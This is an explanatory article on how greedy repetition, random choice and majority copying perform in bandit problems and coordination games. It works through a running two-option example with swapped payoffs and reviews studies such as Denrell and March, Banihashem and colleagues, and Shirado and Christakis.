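# Mixing simple rules in a population of agents: repeating the best, choosing at random and copying the popular

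## The three rules and the problem they address

People, animals and computer programs often have to choose repeatedly among options whose quality they don't know, such as treatments to give, places to forage or advertisements to show. Any such chooser is called an agent, and it can manage with very simple rules. It can repeat whatever has worked best so far, pick at random, or copy what most others do. But an agent that repeats the best may settle on an option too early, one that picks at random never uses what it finds, and one that copies may follow a crowd that is wrong.

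A population that uses all three rules might make up for the weaknesses of each. A stronger claim is that such a population withstands change and error better than a single agent that always works out the best action, or than many copies of that agent. Whether this is true depends heavily on what one compares with what, so the definitions come first.

### The bandit problem

The standard model of this kind of choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, which are called "one-armed bandits" in American slang. A gambler faces a row of them and must decide which to play with each coin. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) trace the problem to Thompson, who in 1933 was considering which of several treatments a doctor should give the next patient. They credit Robbins with the original formal statement in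 1952.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the problem as a loop of T rounds with K options. In each round the agent picks one option and receives a payoff between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that option's distribution, which the agent doesn't know. The agent sees only this payoff, not what the other options would have given. In the simplest version every payoff is either 0 or 1, so the probability of a 1 describes an option completely.

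The problem is hard because the agent sees so little. If it always takes the first option, it can't find out that the second is better. So it has to divide its rounds between exploitation (using the option that now looks best) and exploration (trying others to learn about them). For example, a doctor who gives half her patients the treatment that looks worse will learn faster, but those patients will probably do worse.

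A lone agent that explores gives up rounds it could have used to exploit what it already knows. In a population, some agents can explore while others exploit, provided the explorers' findings reach the rest.

A small example makes this concrete. Take 100 agents and two options, A and B. In every round each agent picks one of them. A pays 1 with probability 0.7 and B pays 1 with probability 0.4; otherwise they pay 0. After round 50 the two probabilities swap, and play goes on to round 100. Nobody tells the agents about the swap. Each agent's payoff is an independent draw, and an option pays just as well when many agents choose it as when few do. (Where crowding lowers the payoff there is congestion, which is a different problem.)

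### Regret

The usual score for a bandit strategy is regret: the average payoff lost by not having chosen the best option every time. Write v(a) for the average payoff of option a, v* for that of the best option, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the options the agent actually chose. Then, in Slivkins's definition,

R(T) = T · v* − [v(a₁) + v(a₂) + … + v(a_T)].

An agent that picks B ten times in the first 50 rounds of the example has a regret of 10 × 0.3 = 3 for those rounds. Luck on particular draws doesn't affect this figure.

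This formula takes the best option to be the same throughout, and in the example it isn't. Over all 100 rounds A and B each average 0.55, so an agent that stuck to A for the whole game would do exactly as well as the best fixed choice, and its regret would come out as zero. *Dynamic* regret, which *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) uses for problems where the payoffs change once, compares the agent with the best option of each round instead:

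R(T) is the expected sum, over all rounds t, of the difference between the best average payoff available in round t and the average payoff of the option chosen in that round.

The agent stuck on A now loses 0.3 points in each of the last 50 rounds, a regret of 15. It can expect 55 points, the same as an agent that tossed a coin in every round, while a perfect chooser would expect 70.

### What each rule does and what it needs

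Under **repeat-the-best**, an agent chooses the option that has given it the highest average payoff so far. It keeps an average for each option it has tried and updates that average each time it uses the option. The agent needs only its own past payoffs, apart from a first try of each option or a starting guess.

How the agent averages matters more than one might expect. Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-control of social learning strategies*, simulated populations of learners whose estimate Q of an option moves a fixed fraction β of the way towards each new payoff:

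new Q = old Q + β × (payoff − old Q), with β = 0.2.

A single failure lowers such an estimate from 0.70 to 0.56, but it lowers a plain average of 50 earlier tries only to about 0.69. Both agents repeat what has worked best, but the one using the plain average gives old successes far more weight.

Under **random choice**, an agent picks each of K options with probability 1/K, using no information beyond the list of options. The exploration rate, μ, is the fraction of all choices in a population that agents make this way. In a population of 100 agents, μ is 0.1 if 10 agents always choose at random and the rest never do, or if all 100 choose at random in a tenth of their rounds. The population is mixed, meaning that its members follow different rules, only in the first case.

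**Imitate-the-popular** is the rule of copying an option because many others have chosen it, without seeing what it paid them. The agent needs to know others' choices, and in particular each option's popularity share, the fraction of the population that chose it in the last round. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* gives a common formula. If n_A agents chose A in the last round and n_B chose B, the copying agent picks A with probability

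n_A^θ / (n_A^θ + n_B^θ).

The number θ is the conformity exponent. Suppose 70 of the 100 agents chose A. With θ = 0, the copier ignores popularity and picks A half the time, which is random choice again. With θ = 1, it copies in proportion and picks A with probability 0.70. With θ = 2, the probability is about 0.84. As θ grows, the rule approaches always picking the most common option, which is how Yaman and colleagues model it. When θ is above 1, copying tends to enlarge any existing majority. This is how herding starts, in which a population settles on one option because agents copy one another, whether or not the option is good.

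Real agents rarely see a whole population. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, model a copier that looks at three others and copies the majority. When 70% of the population is on A, this copier picks A with probability 0.78, so even a sample of three exaggerates A's popularity.

### Copying the popular and copying the successful

Imitate-the-popular is easily confused with payoff-based imitation, which means copying an agent because it earned more. The two rules require different information and can lead to opposite choices.

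| Rule | What the agent must see | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-the-best | its own past payoffs | takes the option with the highest average |
| Random choice | nothing | takes any option with equal probability |
| Imitate-the-popular | others' choices | favours the option that many chose |
| Payoff-based imitation | others' choices and payoffs | favours the option of an agent that earned more |

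Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, studied payoff-based imitation in a population facing a bandit. Each agent remembers only the latest round, in which it sees one other agent's choice and payoff. The obvious rule is "imitate if better": switch whenever the other agent earned more. Schlag proved that this can lower expected payoffs in some bandits. A more cautious rule, switching with a probability proportional to how much more the other agent earned, never does. (With payoffs of only 0 or 1, as in the A and B example, the only possible gap is 1, and the two rules coincide if the cautious one runs at its highest rate.)

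Payoffs are often harder to see than choices. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites recent behavioural experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what they earned. A visible payoff can also mislead. In the example, four in ten of the agents on the worse option have just received a payoff of 1, so for that round they look as successful as anyone.

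Several terms in the literature correspond to imitate-the-popular. McElreath and colleagues use "consensus learning" and note that others use conformity, conformist transmission or majority-rule imitation. The term "random copying" is easy to misread. It means copying an individual picked at random, which reproduces the popularity shares (θ = 1), so it has little to do with choosing at random among the options.

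### The utility maximiser, and three comparisons

A utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected value according to its own model and goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) includes among the components of expected utility theory a utility function, which gives each consequence a number, and a probability function, which supplies numbers between 0 and 1. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of each consequence by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the largest sum. If it cares only about points in the current round, and believes that A yields points with probability 0.65 and B with 0.5, it takes A.

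Unlike repeat-the-best, a maximiser that cares about all the remaining rounds will sometimes take B, because what it would learn may be worth more than the payoff it gives up. The argument that maximisers are brittle because they never explore therefore applies to repeat-the-best rather than to this kind of maximiser.

The definition doesn't guarantee a good model or a good goal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality, concerned with whether an agent's attitudes fit together. The theory doesn't assess whether the beliefs are reasonable or the desires appropriate. So the claim that a mixed population is more robust than a maximiser covers at least three different comparisons.

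One comparison is with a single optimal agent. If that agent has the right model, including the right chance of a swap, no rule using the same information can earn more on average, by definition. A mixed population of 100 agents could still do better, but only because it draws 100 payoffs a round while the single agent draws one.

That advantage disappears against many identical maximisers. The result then depends on whether they share what they see and whether being identical makes them act alike. If they share data and break ties the same way, all 100 would take A in the same round and learn nothing about B, unless their shared plan has some of them choose B. Without shared data, each has to explore on its own.

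The maximiser may also have a wrong model or a wrong goal. An agent certain that payoffs never change will attribute its first failures on A after round 50 to bad luck. An agent that values agreement for its own sake may stay with the crowd even when it knows the crowd's choice is worse. A mixed population is most likely to beat maximisers like these, because none of its three rules relies on an explicit model of the world, although repeat-the-best with a plain average also keeps counting old evidence in much the same way as the first agent. Beating them would give no reason to expect the mixed population to beat an optimal agent.

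### Robust and brittle

A population or an agent is robust if it loses little when the environment changes or its assumptions turn out to be wrong, and brittle if it loses a lot. Judging this requires measuring both its payoff while the environment is stable and how quickly it recovers after a change.

In the example, the expected payoff per agent is 0.4 + 0.3q, where q is the fraction of the population on the better option. With 90 agents on A at round 50, the payoff is 0.67. If nobody moves, the swap cuts it to 0.43. The recovery time is the number of rounds until the payoff returns to 0.67, which requires 90 agents on B.

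Either measurement alone is misleading. A population that only ever chooses at random earns 0.55 both before and after the swap, so it counts as recovering instantly, but only because it had no earlier gains to lose.

An experiment much like the example shows that a high overall score can hide slow adaptation. In *Conformity and Group Performance*, Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023) had 240 students choose between two buttons for 100 rounds, some alone and most in groups of three that decided by majority. After round 60 the better button became the worse one. In the high-conformity groups, a player gained a point for siding with the majority and lost two for dissenting. Those groups picked the better button 79% of the time before the change and 37% after it, compared with 63% and 54% for individuals. Over the whole game, the averages were roughly 62% for the groups and 59% for individuals,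 so a single overall score would have put the groups slightly ahead even though they were the slowest to adapt. They were slow to switch even though players saw what the other button would have given them and so didn't need to explore.

The two measurements may conflict. Exploration lowers payoff while nothing changes, but a strategy that explores less may keep a bad option longer after a change, according to *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008). The best kind of copying can also depend on the measurement. Yaman and colleagues reversed the payoffs halfway through their simulations and scored populations that combined individual learners with one kind of copier. Copying the top earner did better soon after the reversal, but by the end, copying the majority did better wherever the payoffs of the two options overlapped heavily.

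### Separate literatures

No one person or school invented the combination of these rules. Bandit theory grew out of clinical trials and statistics and is now largely part of machine learning. Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive culture*, describe research on copying that spans biology, psychology, anthropology, archaeology, economics, computer science and robotics. Zheng and colleagues still treat learning from one's own payoffs and imitating the more successful as two distinct paradigms, each suited to its own research questions.

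Combining what each field knows about its own rule isn't enough to predict how a mix of rules will behave. Russell Golman compared populations in which everyone uses the same learning rule with populations that mix two rules, one of which is to imitate the best. In certain games, the mixed populations almost always reached an equilibrium that the uniform ones almost never did, and even a very small chance of using the second rule could change where a population ended up.

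## Repeating what has paid best

Machine-learning researchers call repeat-the-best the greedy algorithm, or greedy choice, because the agent only exploits, always taking the option with the highest average payoff so far.

The agent doesn't have to store its whole history. If an option has paid an average of m over n tries and now pays x, then

new average = m + (x − m) / (n + 1).

An agent needs only two numbers per option to track its average payoff. Each new payoff can move that average less than the one before it, from up to 0.5 for the second to at most 0.01 for the hundredth.

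### One try of each option

In the running example, A pays 1 with probability 0.7 and B pays 1 with probability 0.4. The probabilities swap after round 50. Suppose an agent tries each option once, keeps whichever paid more, tosses a coin if they paid the same, and never reconsiders.

| First try of A | First try of B | Probability | Agent settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | B |
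| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | A or B, by coin toss |
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | A or B, by coin toss |

The agent ends up on A with probability 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65. It then earns an average of 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.595 per round, slightly more than the 0.55 from random choice. After the swap it earns 0.505, less than random choice.

A longer trial doesn't solve this. With three tries of each option, the agent settles on A with probability 0.77 and earns an average of 0.63 per round before the swap, but only 0.47 afterwards. These two figures always add up to 1.10, because the average payoffs of A and B do. So once an agent like this has settled, what it learned in the trial doesn't raise its average earnings across the two halves.

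A properly greedy agent keeps updating its averages, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose A gave a reward of 1 on the first try and B gave 0. A's average can never fall back to zero because it now includes a success, while B's stays at zero because the agent never tries B again. The agent therefore stays on A even after the swap. The same happens in reverse if only B succeeded. If neither succeeded, the agent keeps choosing at random until one does, then stays with that one. These cases cover 72% of agents and leave about 19% of all agents permanently on B. Only the other 28%, whose first tries both succeeded, can later change which option they prefer.

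### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. An agent that overrates an option keeps using it and discovers the mistake, but one that underrates an option avoids it and so never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

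The 35% of agents who settle on B after trying each option once make both errors. They initially overestimate B, at 0.74 on average, but using it brings their estimate down to the true 0.40. They also underestimate A, at 0.40 on average against a true 0.70, and using B doesn't correct that estimate.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that this can happen even if an agent only samples an option less, without avoiding it completely. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. It then takes the plain average of everything it has seen. The expected result is −0.141 instead of 0, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. This is because ten new draws shrink a first average of +1 to an expected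 1/6, while one new draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so it is largest for noisy options.

Denrell proved that Bayesian learners, who weigh each sample correctly, have no bias on average. But with normal distributions, most of them still underestimate an option if good early results lead them to sample it more. The average is unbiased because a few large overestimates balance the many small underestimates.

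As evidence from outside the models, Denrell cites experiments on individual risk taking, research that uses the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and field data on risk taking by executives.

Denrell and March offer the effect as an explanation of why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and novelty. A habit of repeating success works against any option that happens to start badly, so people and organisations may avoid risky or new options without disliking risk or novelty. The bias shrinks if the agent learns more slowly, less precisely, or with a less reliable memory, but such an agent also stays longer with options that really are bad.

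In the running example, forgetting loosens the lock-in. If an agent starts with a guess of 0.5 for both options and moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new payoff, its estimates are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B after one success on A and one failure on B. Two failures in a row on A then lower A's estimate to 0.384, and the agent goes back to B, which the agent with plain averages would never have done.

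### Remembering only the last result

Win-stay lose-shift is the extreme case of forgetting. An agent keeps the same option after a success and switches after a failure. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) credits Robbins with proposing the rule as an early bandit algorithm, while *Evolutionary games on graphs* traces the idea back to Thorndike in 1911.

In the running example, this agent leaves A after 30% of its rounds there and leaves B after 60%. In the long run, it must switch from A to B as often as from B to A. If q is the share of rounds it spends on A, then 0.3q = 0.6(1 − q), which gives q = 2/3 and an average payoff of 0.60. When the options swap, the payoff drops to 0.50 for one round, rises to 0.59 in the next, and then returns to 0.60.

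An agent that remembers a single result does slightly better before the swap than the one that settles after two tries, and much better after it. This is mainly because two tries are a poor basis for a permanent choice, rather than because win-stay lose-shift is a strong rule. An agent using win-stay lose-shift never improves, and even after five thousand rounds it would still choose the worse option a third of the time. It also does badly when success is rare. If A succeeded 10% of the time and B 5%, the agent would switch almost constantly and choose A in only 51% of rounds.

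The rule also works with payoffs other than 0 and 1. The agent can use an aspiration level, a threshold above which a recent payoff counts as a win. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) connects this to satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that an agent may accept a small shortfall from the best but not a large one. The agent keeps its policy while it believes the policy is close enough to the best, and can experiment otherwise. The threshold therefore determines how much the agent explores. If it is too low, the agent locks in to one choice, much as a greedy agent does.

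The quick switching can be a strength against other players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better in any single round by defecting. Pavlov, a win-stay lose-shift strategy, can beat the better-known tit-for-tat (copy the other player's last move) when players sometimes make mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating after an accidental defection. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, the other does badly and switches to defection. Both then do badly, so both switch back to cooperation.

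A player who switches by a fixed rule is easy to predict. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* cites evidence that people play rock-paper-scissors roughly this way, and examines how an opponent can use such habits to win nearly every round.

### When everyone can see the record

Sharing results may help against the hot stove effect, since an option that failed one agent may have worked well for others. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyses how much it helps. The paper's model, motivated by online reviews, has two options that each give a reward of 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities. Agents arrive one at a time, choose once and leave. Each sees the full record of earlier choices and rewards, which starts with N₀ results for each option. The agents are short-sighted, so each chooses what looks best for itself and none explores to help later agents.

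If all of them are greedy, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better option is at least

(constant) × (1/√N₀) × e^(−c·N₀·Δ²),

where Δ is the gap between the two average payoffs and c is another constant. The result requires that neither option pays almost always or almost never. When the gap is smaller than roughly 1/√N₀, the last factor hardly matters and the bound falls only with the square root of N₀. A hundred times as much starting data then lowers it only tenfold. When the gap is large, the starting data usually reveal the better option and the bound becomes tiny.

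The most obvious failure occurs when every early result on the better option is 0. With A's success rate of 0.7 and ten results, the chance of this is about six in a million. The proof uses a much more likely case, in which the better option's starting average is slightly below the worse option's true average, and the worse option's running average never falls that low. No agent then ever has a reason to try the better option. When the gap between the options' true averages is small, the first event has a roughly constant probability and the second a probability of about 1/√N₀. The events are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

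After such a failure, each agent loses Δ on average, so expected regret grows in proportion to T, the number of agents. With the best bandit algorithms, it grows only with log T.

Correct prior beliefs don't solve the problem either. Suppose the two average payoffs are drawn from a distribution that everyone knows, and option 1's expected payoff is initially higher by 0.1. If each agent picks the option with the higher expected payoff, then with probability at least 0.1 nobody ever tries option 2, even though it is sometimes the better one. Rational beliefs don't drift in a predictable direction, so option 1's expected advantage, averaged over all possible histories, stays at 0.1. In every history where somebody switches, that advantage has fallen to zero or below by the time of the switch. The histories where nobody switches must therefore contribute at least 0.1 to the average, and since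 the advantage can't exceed 1, their total probability must be at least 0.1.

Agents do much better with a little optimism, which in this model means adding a bonus of √(η/n) to the average of an option with n results. The bonus is larger for options with fewer results. If everyone's optimism or pessimism stays within this margin, the failure probability is still at least about e^(−c·η) for some constant c. Pessimists fail about as often as plain greedy agents. But Banihashem and colleagues proved that a small fraction of optimists can be enough to help the whole group. The optimists try the better option until there are enough results to show its quality, and then the others choose it too. Any fixed fraction of optimists brings the group's regret down to the optimal rate if their optimism grows with log T. This is probably the clearest mathematical argument for adding a few agents of another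 kind to a population of repeaters, though it depends on everyone seeing the optimists' results.

A group can still fail when its members each choose more than once and so have a reason of their own to experiment. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) gave each arriving agent m choices in a row instead of one. One motivating case is people who try several prompts on an AI system and share what worked. The agents have independent Beta-distributed priors, see the full record, pay a small cost for each choice and may skip a round. The group fails with a probability of at least q^m, where q is a positive number that depends on the prior, and regret still grows in proportion to the number of agents.

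The running example shows why. Suppose A's first three tries all fail, which has a probability of 2.7%, and everyone knows that B yields 0.4 on average. An agent that first treated every success rate as equally likely now estimates A's at 0.2. One success would raise this estimate only to 0.33, still below B's 0.4, so an agent with two choices left has nothing to gain from trying A.

The bound shrinks quickly as m grows, but how fast the true failure probability falls is an open question. Agents who live forever avoid the problem, because each can eventually find the best option alone. Greedy choice can also work well without deliberate exploration if agents differ enough in their circumstances and payoffs depend linearly on those circumstances, because the agents' varied choices then supply the missing information. A very large number of nearly optimal options can help too.

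All these results assume that the options never change. If the options swap payoffs, a good shared record can do more harm than a bad one. Suppose the 100 agents each try A and B once, pool the results, and then all repeat the option with the best common average. With 100 results per option, they are almost certain to identify A as the better one, and each earns 0.70 per round. After the swap at round 50, they each earn 0.40. The common average for A sinks slowly, to about 0.55 by round 100, but B's stays near the 0.40 of its first trials, so nobody ever goes back to B.

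### How exploitation crowds out exploration

An agent that repeats its best option so far can get stuck even when its estimates are right. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes how this happens in organisations. They get better at what they practise, which raises the return from the familiar activity and leads to more practice. A superior activity can then lose out simply because nobody has learned to do it well. For example, a firm might earn 0.7 with its old method and expect 0.4 in its first months with a new one. It is correct that the old method earns more now, even if the new one would eventually earn 0.9.

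Feedback also favours exploitation, because the returns from exploration are less certain than the returns from exploitation, arrive later, and often go to some other part of the organisation. An organisation that learns from results will therefore learn to exploit faster than it learns to explore. March concluded that such adaptation tends to be effective in the short run and self-destructive in the long run.

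March illustrated the loss of variety with a simulation of 50 people holding beliefs about 30 features of the world. They learn from a shared organisational code, and the code changes to reflect the beliefs of whichever people are more accurate than it is. Over time everyone comes to agree, whether or not they are right, and learning stops. When each feature had a 2% probability of flipping in each period, the accuracy of the code rose at first and then fell to the level of chance, because people who all believed the same thing could no longer correct one another.

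### What the rule adds to a mixed population

Slow learners kept March's organisation learning for longer. With the same average learning rate, a mix of people who adopted the organisation's code quickly and people who adopted it slowly ended up knowing more than a group that all learned at the same speed. The slow learners held on to their own beliefs long enough for the code to pick up the correct ones, though until the group converged, most of the benefit went to the fast learners. The slow learners are only roughly equivalent to agents that repeat the best, because nobody in this model sees payoffs directly, but they similarly help to preserve alternatives.

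Agents that repeat the best give the population a memory, because their choices depend on their own past payoffs and not on what is currently popular. Suppose 40 of the 100 agents follow this rule, and each has tried both options once and settled on the one that paid it more. On average, 26 of them are on A and 14 are on B, the worse option. If the other 60 agents all move to B, about a quarter of the population is still on A, so other agents can still see it in use. If the payoffs of A and B then swap, the 14 agents who settled on B already have the better option.

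This reserve exists only because the agents made their mistakes separately. If all 40 shared one record, they would all choose the same option. It would more often be the right one before the swap, but no agent would be using the other. Even with private records, they can only preserve options that some of them have already settled on. If a third option appeared, or one they had all abandoned became the best, agents following a different rule would have to find it.

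## Choosing at random

An agent that picks at random is as likely to try an option that everyone has abandoned as one that everyone likes. It therefore earns 0.55 per round in the running example both before and after the swap, and never benefits from what it finds. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, saw much the same on a harder problem. Groups of 16 simulated agents spent 15 rounds looking for the highest-scoring cell on a grid of about ten thousand. Groups that always picked at random stayed at 39 to 47 points out of 100, while every group that learned from results averaged at least 84 by the last round.

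Random choice is useful only in small amounts, alongside rules that use the information it produces. It keeps every option sampled, so an agent can notice when a neglected option improves. It can also move a group out of an arrangement that no single member can improve, and this works even when all the options are equally good.

### Epsilon-greedy choice

The simplest way to add randomness to repeat-the-best is epsilon-greedy choice. In each round, the agent picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the option with the best average reward so far. A random pick can also land on that option, so an agent with K options chooses it with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each other option with probability ε/K (*Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems*, 2014). With two options and ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 95% and 5%.

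Occasional random choices keep the agent from locking in permanently, as the greedy agent can. An agent whose first try of A happened to fail will try A again after 20 rounds on average, and will keep trying it until its estimate is about right. But the agent never stops exploring. Even once it knows that A is better, it still takes B in 5% of rounds and loses 0.3 points each time, so it averages 0.685 instead of 0.70. Over a million rounds, it loses 15,000 points.

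If payoffs never change, the agent can avoid most of this cost by exploring less as it learns. Slivkins analyses a schedule in which ε in round t is

ε = t^(−1/3) × (K log t)^(1/3).

With two options, this gives about 24% random choices in round 1,000 and 3% in round one million. Regret then grows no faster than roughly t^(2/3), so the average loss per round goes to zero. Reducing random choices faster can bring regret down to the order of log T, according to *Online Learning* (2018), but setting that schedule requires knowing a minimum for the gap between the best option and the rest. Choosing blindly among all the options is also wasteful. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that more sophisticated strategies achieve regret of about √T. Ignoring constants, that means a regret of 1,000 instead of 10,000 over a million rounds.

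A shrinking ε is a problem if the environment changes late. *Intrinsically Motivated Acquisition of Modular Slow Features for Humanoids* (2017) describes a test of this on a learning algorithm for robots. The experimenters let the algorithm settle, waited until ε had fallen to a chosen level, and then abruptly changed its input. The algorithm consistently learned the new best policy if ε was still above a "point-of-no-return" when the input changed, but kept the old policy if ε was below it.

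Even with a constant ε, an agent that uses plain averages can be slow to adapt. By round 50, an epsilon-greedy agent that has favoured A has about 47 results from A and two or three from B. After the swap, A's average falls and B's rises, but if the agent keeps favouring A, the expected values of the two averages meet only in round 100, at 0.55. Some agents will switch sooner by luck. To act in time on the fresh evidence from random picks, an agent also has to discount old evidence.

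A population gathers evidence much faster than a lone agent, which with ε = 0.1 tries B once every 20 rounds on average. With 100 agents and the same exploration rate, about ten agents choose at random in each round, and about five of them choose B. Ten rounds after the swap, they have produced about 50 new results for B, enough to estimate its payoff to within about 0.065 (one standard error). The payoffs of A and B differ by 0.3, so anyone who could see those results would spot the change.

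Agents lose an average of 0.015 each per round whether ten of them always choose at random or all 100 do so a tenth of the time. In the first case, though, the whole loss falls on those ten, who each lose 0.15 per round.

### A state that nobody can improve

The network colouring game, in which no option is better than any other, shows the other use of randomness. Each player controls one node of a network and chooses its colour. The group succeeds when no two linked nodes have the same colour, but players see only their neighbours. A greedy player picks the colour that clashes with the fewest neighbours.

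*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) shows how greedy play gets stuck with just six players and two colours. Two middle players are linked to each other, and each is also linked to two outer players. Suppose both middle players are red and all four outer players are blue. The outer players have no clashes, so they stay blue. Each middle player clashes with one neighbour but would clash with two if it turned blue, so it stays red. The players therefore never reach a solution, although the network has one.

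If all six start with random colours and then play greedily, they get stuck like this with probability 29/120, or about 24%. An outer player can free them by making an apparently pointless switch to red. Its middle neighbour then has two red neighbours and only one blue one, so blue becomes the better choice for it, and the players can then resolve the remaining conflicts.

### Adding noisy bots to groups of people

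In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether a little randomness could free groups of people in the same way. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games, each on a new network of 20 nodes with three colours. Every network had a solution, and the players had five minutes to find one. Each player earned $2 for taking part and up to $3 more depending on how fast the whole network was solved, so nobody gained from solving only their own part of it.

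In most games, three simple programs (bots) took the place of three people. Each bot made a decision every 1.5 seconds. It picked one of the three colours at random with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30%, depending on the game, and otherwise played greedily. The experimenters put the bots in the three best-connected positions, the three least-connected positions, or random positions. They ran 20 games for each of the nine combinations of probability and position, and compared these with 30 games without bots.

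The groups without bots solved 20 of their 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Unsolved games count as 300 seconds here and in the table.

| Position of the bots | 0% random | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 12 of 20; 170.6 s | **17 of 20; 103.1 s** | 10 of 20; 298.1 s |
| Random | 9 of 20; 300.0 s | 11 of 20; 269.1 s | 10 of 20; 297.3 s |
| Peripheral | 10 of 20; 267.2 s | 13 of 20; 159.3 s | 14 of 20; 70.6 s |

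Central bots with 10% noise cut the median time by more than half. Central bots with no noise reduced the number of clashes, but the clashes that no single player could resolve lasted longer. People near these bots also made fewer unusual choices, so they were more likely to get stuck. Bots with 30% noise broke up such deadlocks faster but kept creating new clashes, and players across the network became more erratic. Only the 10% bots reduced both the number of clashes and the time spent in deadlock.

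Position mattered because a central bot had at least six neighbours in most games, while a peripheral one had very few. A central bot's random choices therefore disturbed more people, some of whom began to experiment as well. When central bots chose at random 10% of the time, the well-connected human players became more random and the peripheral ones less so. Deadlocks became shorter even between people with no link to a bot.

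The bots added very little randomness. If people and bots chose equally often, the random choices of three bots with 10% noise would make up only about 1.5% of all choices in the network. People added some randomness too. In the games without bots, they made a choice that increased clashes in about 4% of the opportunities to do so. Those games were solved most often when the best-connected players made such choices at an intermediate rate.

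The difference between 17 of 20 and 20 of 30 could easily be chance, so the main evidence for the result is the solution times. Comparing these with the times of the groups without bots gave p = 0.015, but this was one of nine such comparisons. Multiplying by nine to correct for this gives 0.135, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. However, an overall test had already rejected the hypothesis that all ten groups were alike (p = 0.024). After adjusting for how many solutions each network had, the p-value for central 10% bots was 0.005, which stays just below 0.05 after the same correction.

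That adjustment matters because the networks had between 6 and 13,824 valid colourings. Chance differences in difficulty may help explain the oddest entry in the table, the median of 70.6 seconds for peripheral bots with 30% noise. It is the shortest median, yet six of those 20 games went unsolved and the difference from the groups without bots was not significant. Central bots with 10% noise helped most on networks with few solutions. The experiment is good evidence that a little noise in the right part of the network can help, but 20 games per combination are too few to establish that 10% is the best amount.

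In 20 other games, Shirado and Christakis fixed the three central nodes at colours taken from a known solution. These groups did not do significantly better than groups with the 10% bots, which used only their neighbours' colours. When another 340 people played knowing which of their neighbours were bots, the benefit didn't clearly shrink. However, people reported being less satisfied with their neighbours the noisier the bots were, so an agent can help the group while making its neighbours less satisfied.

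### When to make the random choice

In their simulations, Jones and colleagues replaced the people with greedy agents and varied when the other agents acted at random. Their networks had 50 or 500 nodes, an average of 2 or 20 neighbours per node, and only two colours. Under one rule, an agent could choose at random at any time, as the bots in the experiment did. Under another, it did so only if it couldn't find a colour that avoided clashes.

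The six-player network shows the trade-off. Let ρ be the fraction of agents that sometimes act at random. If they can do so at any time, one such agent anywhere in the network is enough to free the group, so the group stays stuck with probability 29/120 × (1 − ρ)⁶. If they can do so only when they have a clash, at least one of the two middle players must be such an agent, and the probability is 29/120 × (1 − ρ)². When half the agents are random, these probabilities are about 0.4% and 6%.

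When there are few random agents, it is better to let them act at any time. When there are many, this rule can still work well on small, sparse networks, provided each agent only rarely acts at random. If they do so often, needless changes keep the network from settling. On large, sparse networks, Jones and colleagues found no good setting for the rule. In a population made up almost entirely of random agents, the best rule was for an agent to choose at random only if it had a clash it couldn't avoid and none of its neighbours had just changed colour. Populations using this rule nearly always found a solution.

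Greedy agents removed clashes faster at first than agents using any of the random rules, who overtook them only later. With three colours the networks that cause deadlock are larger and more complex, so the formulas don't carry over directly to the human experiment.

Noise can also push a group towards the worse outcome. *Occasional errors can benefit coordination* (Gächter, 2017), a commentary on the experiment, gives the example of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. In models where players sometimes make mistakes, groups tend to end up hunting rabbits. This makes sense because a stag hunter catches nothing if their partner makes a mistake, while a rabbit hunter still catches a rabbit.

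The effect of having many neighbours also depends on the game. In the colouring simulations, each random change caused more clashes when agents had more neighbours. In games where agents gain by making the same choice, *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) proves that better-connected agents do not need to choose as carefully.

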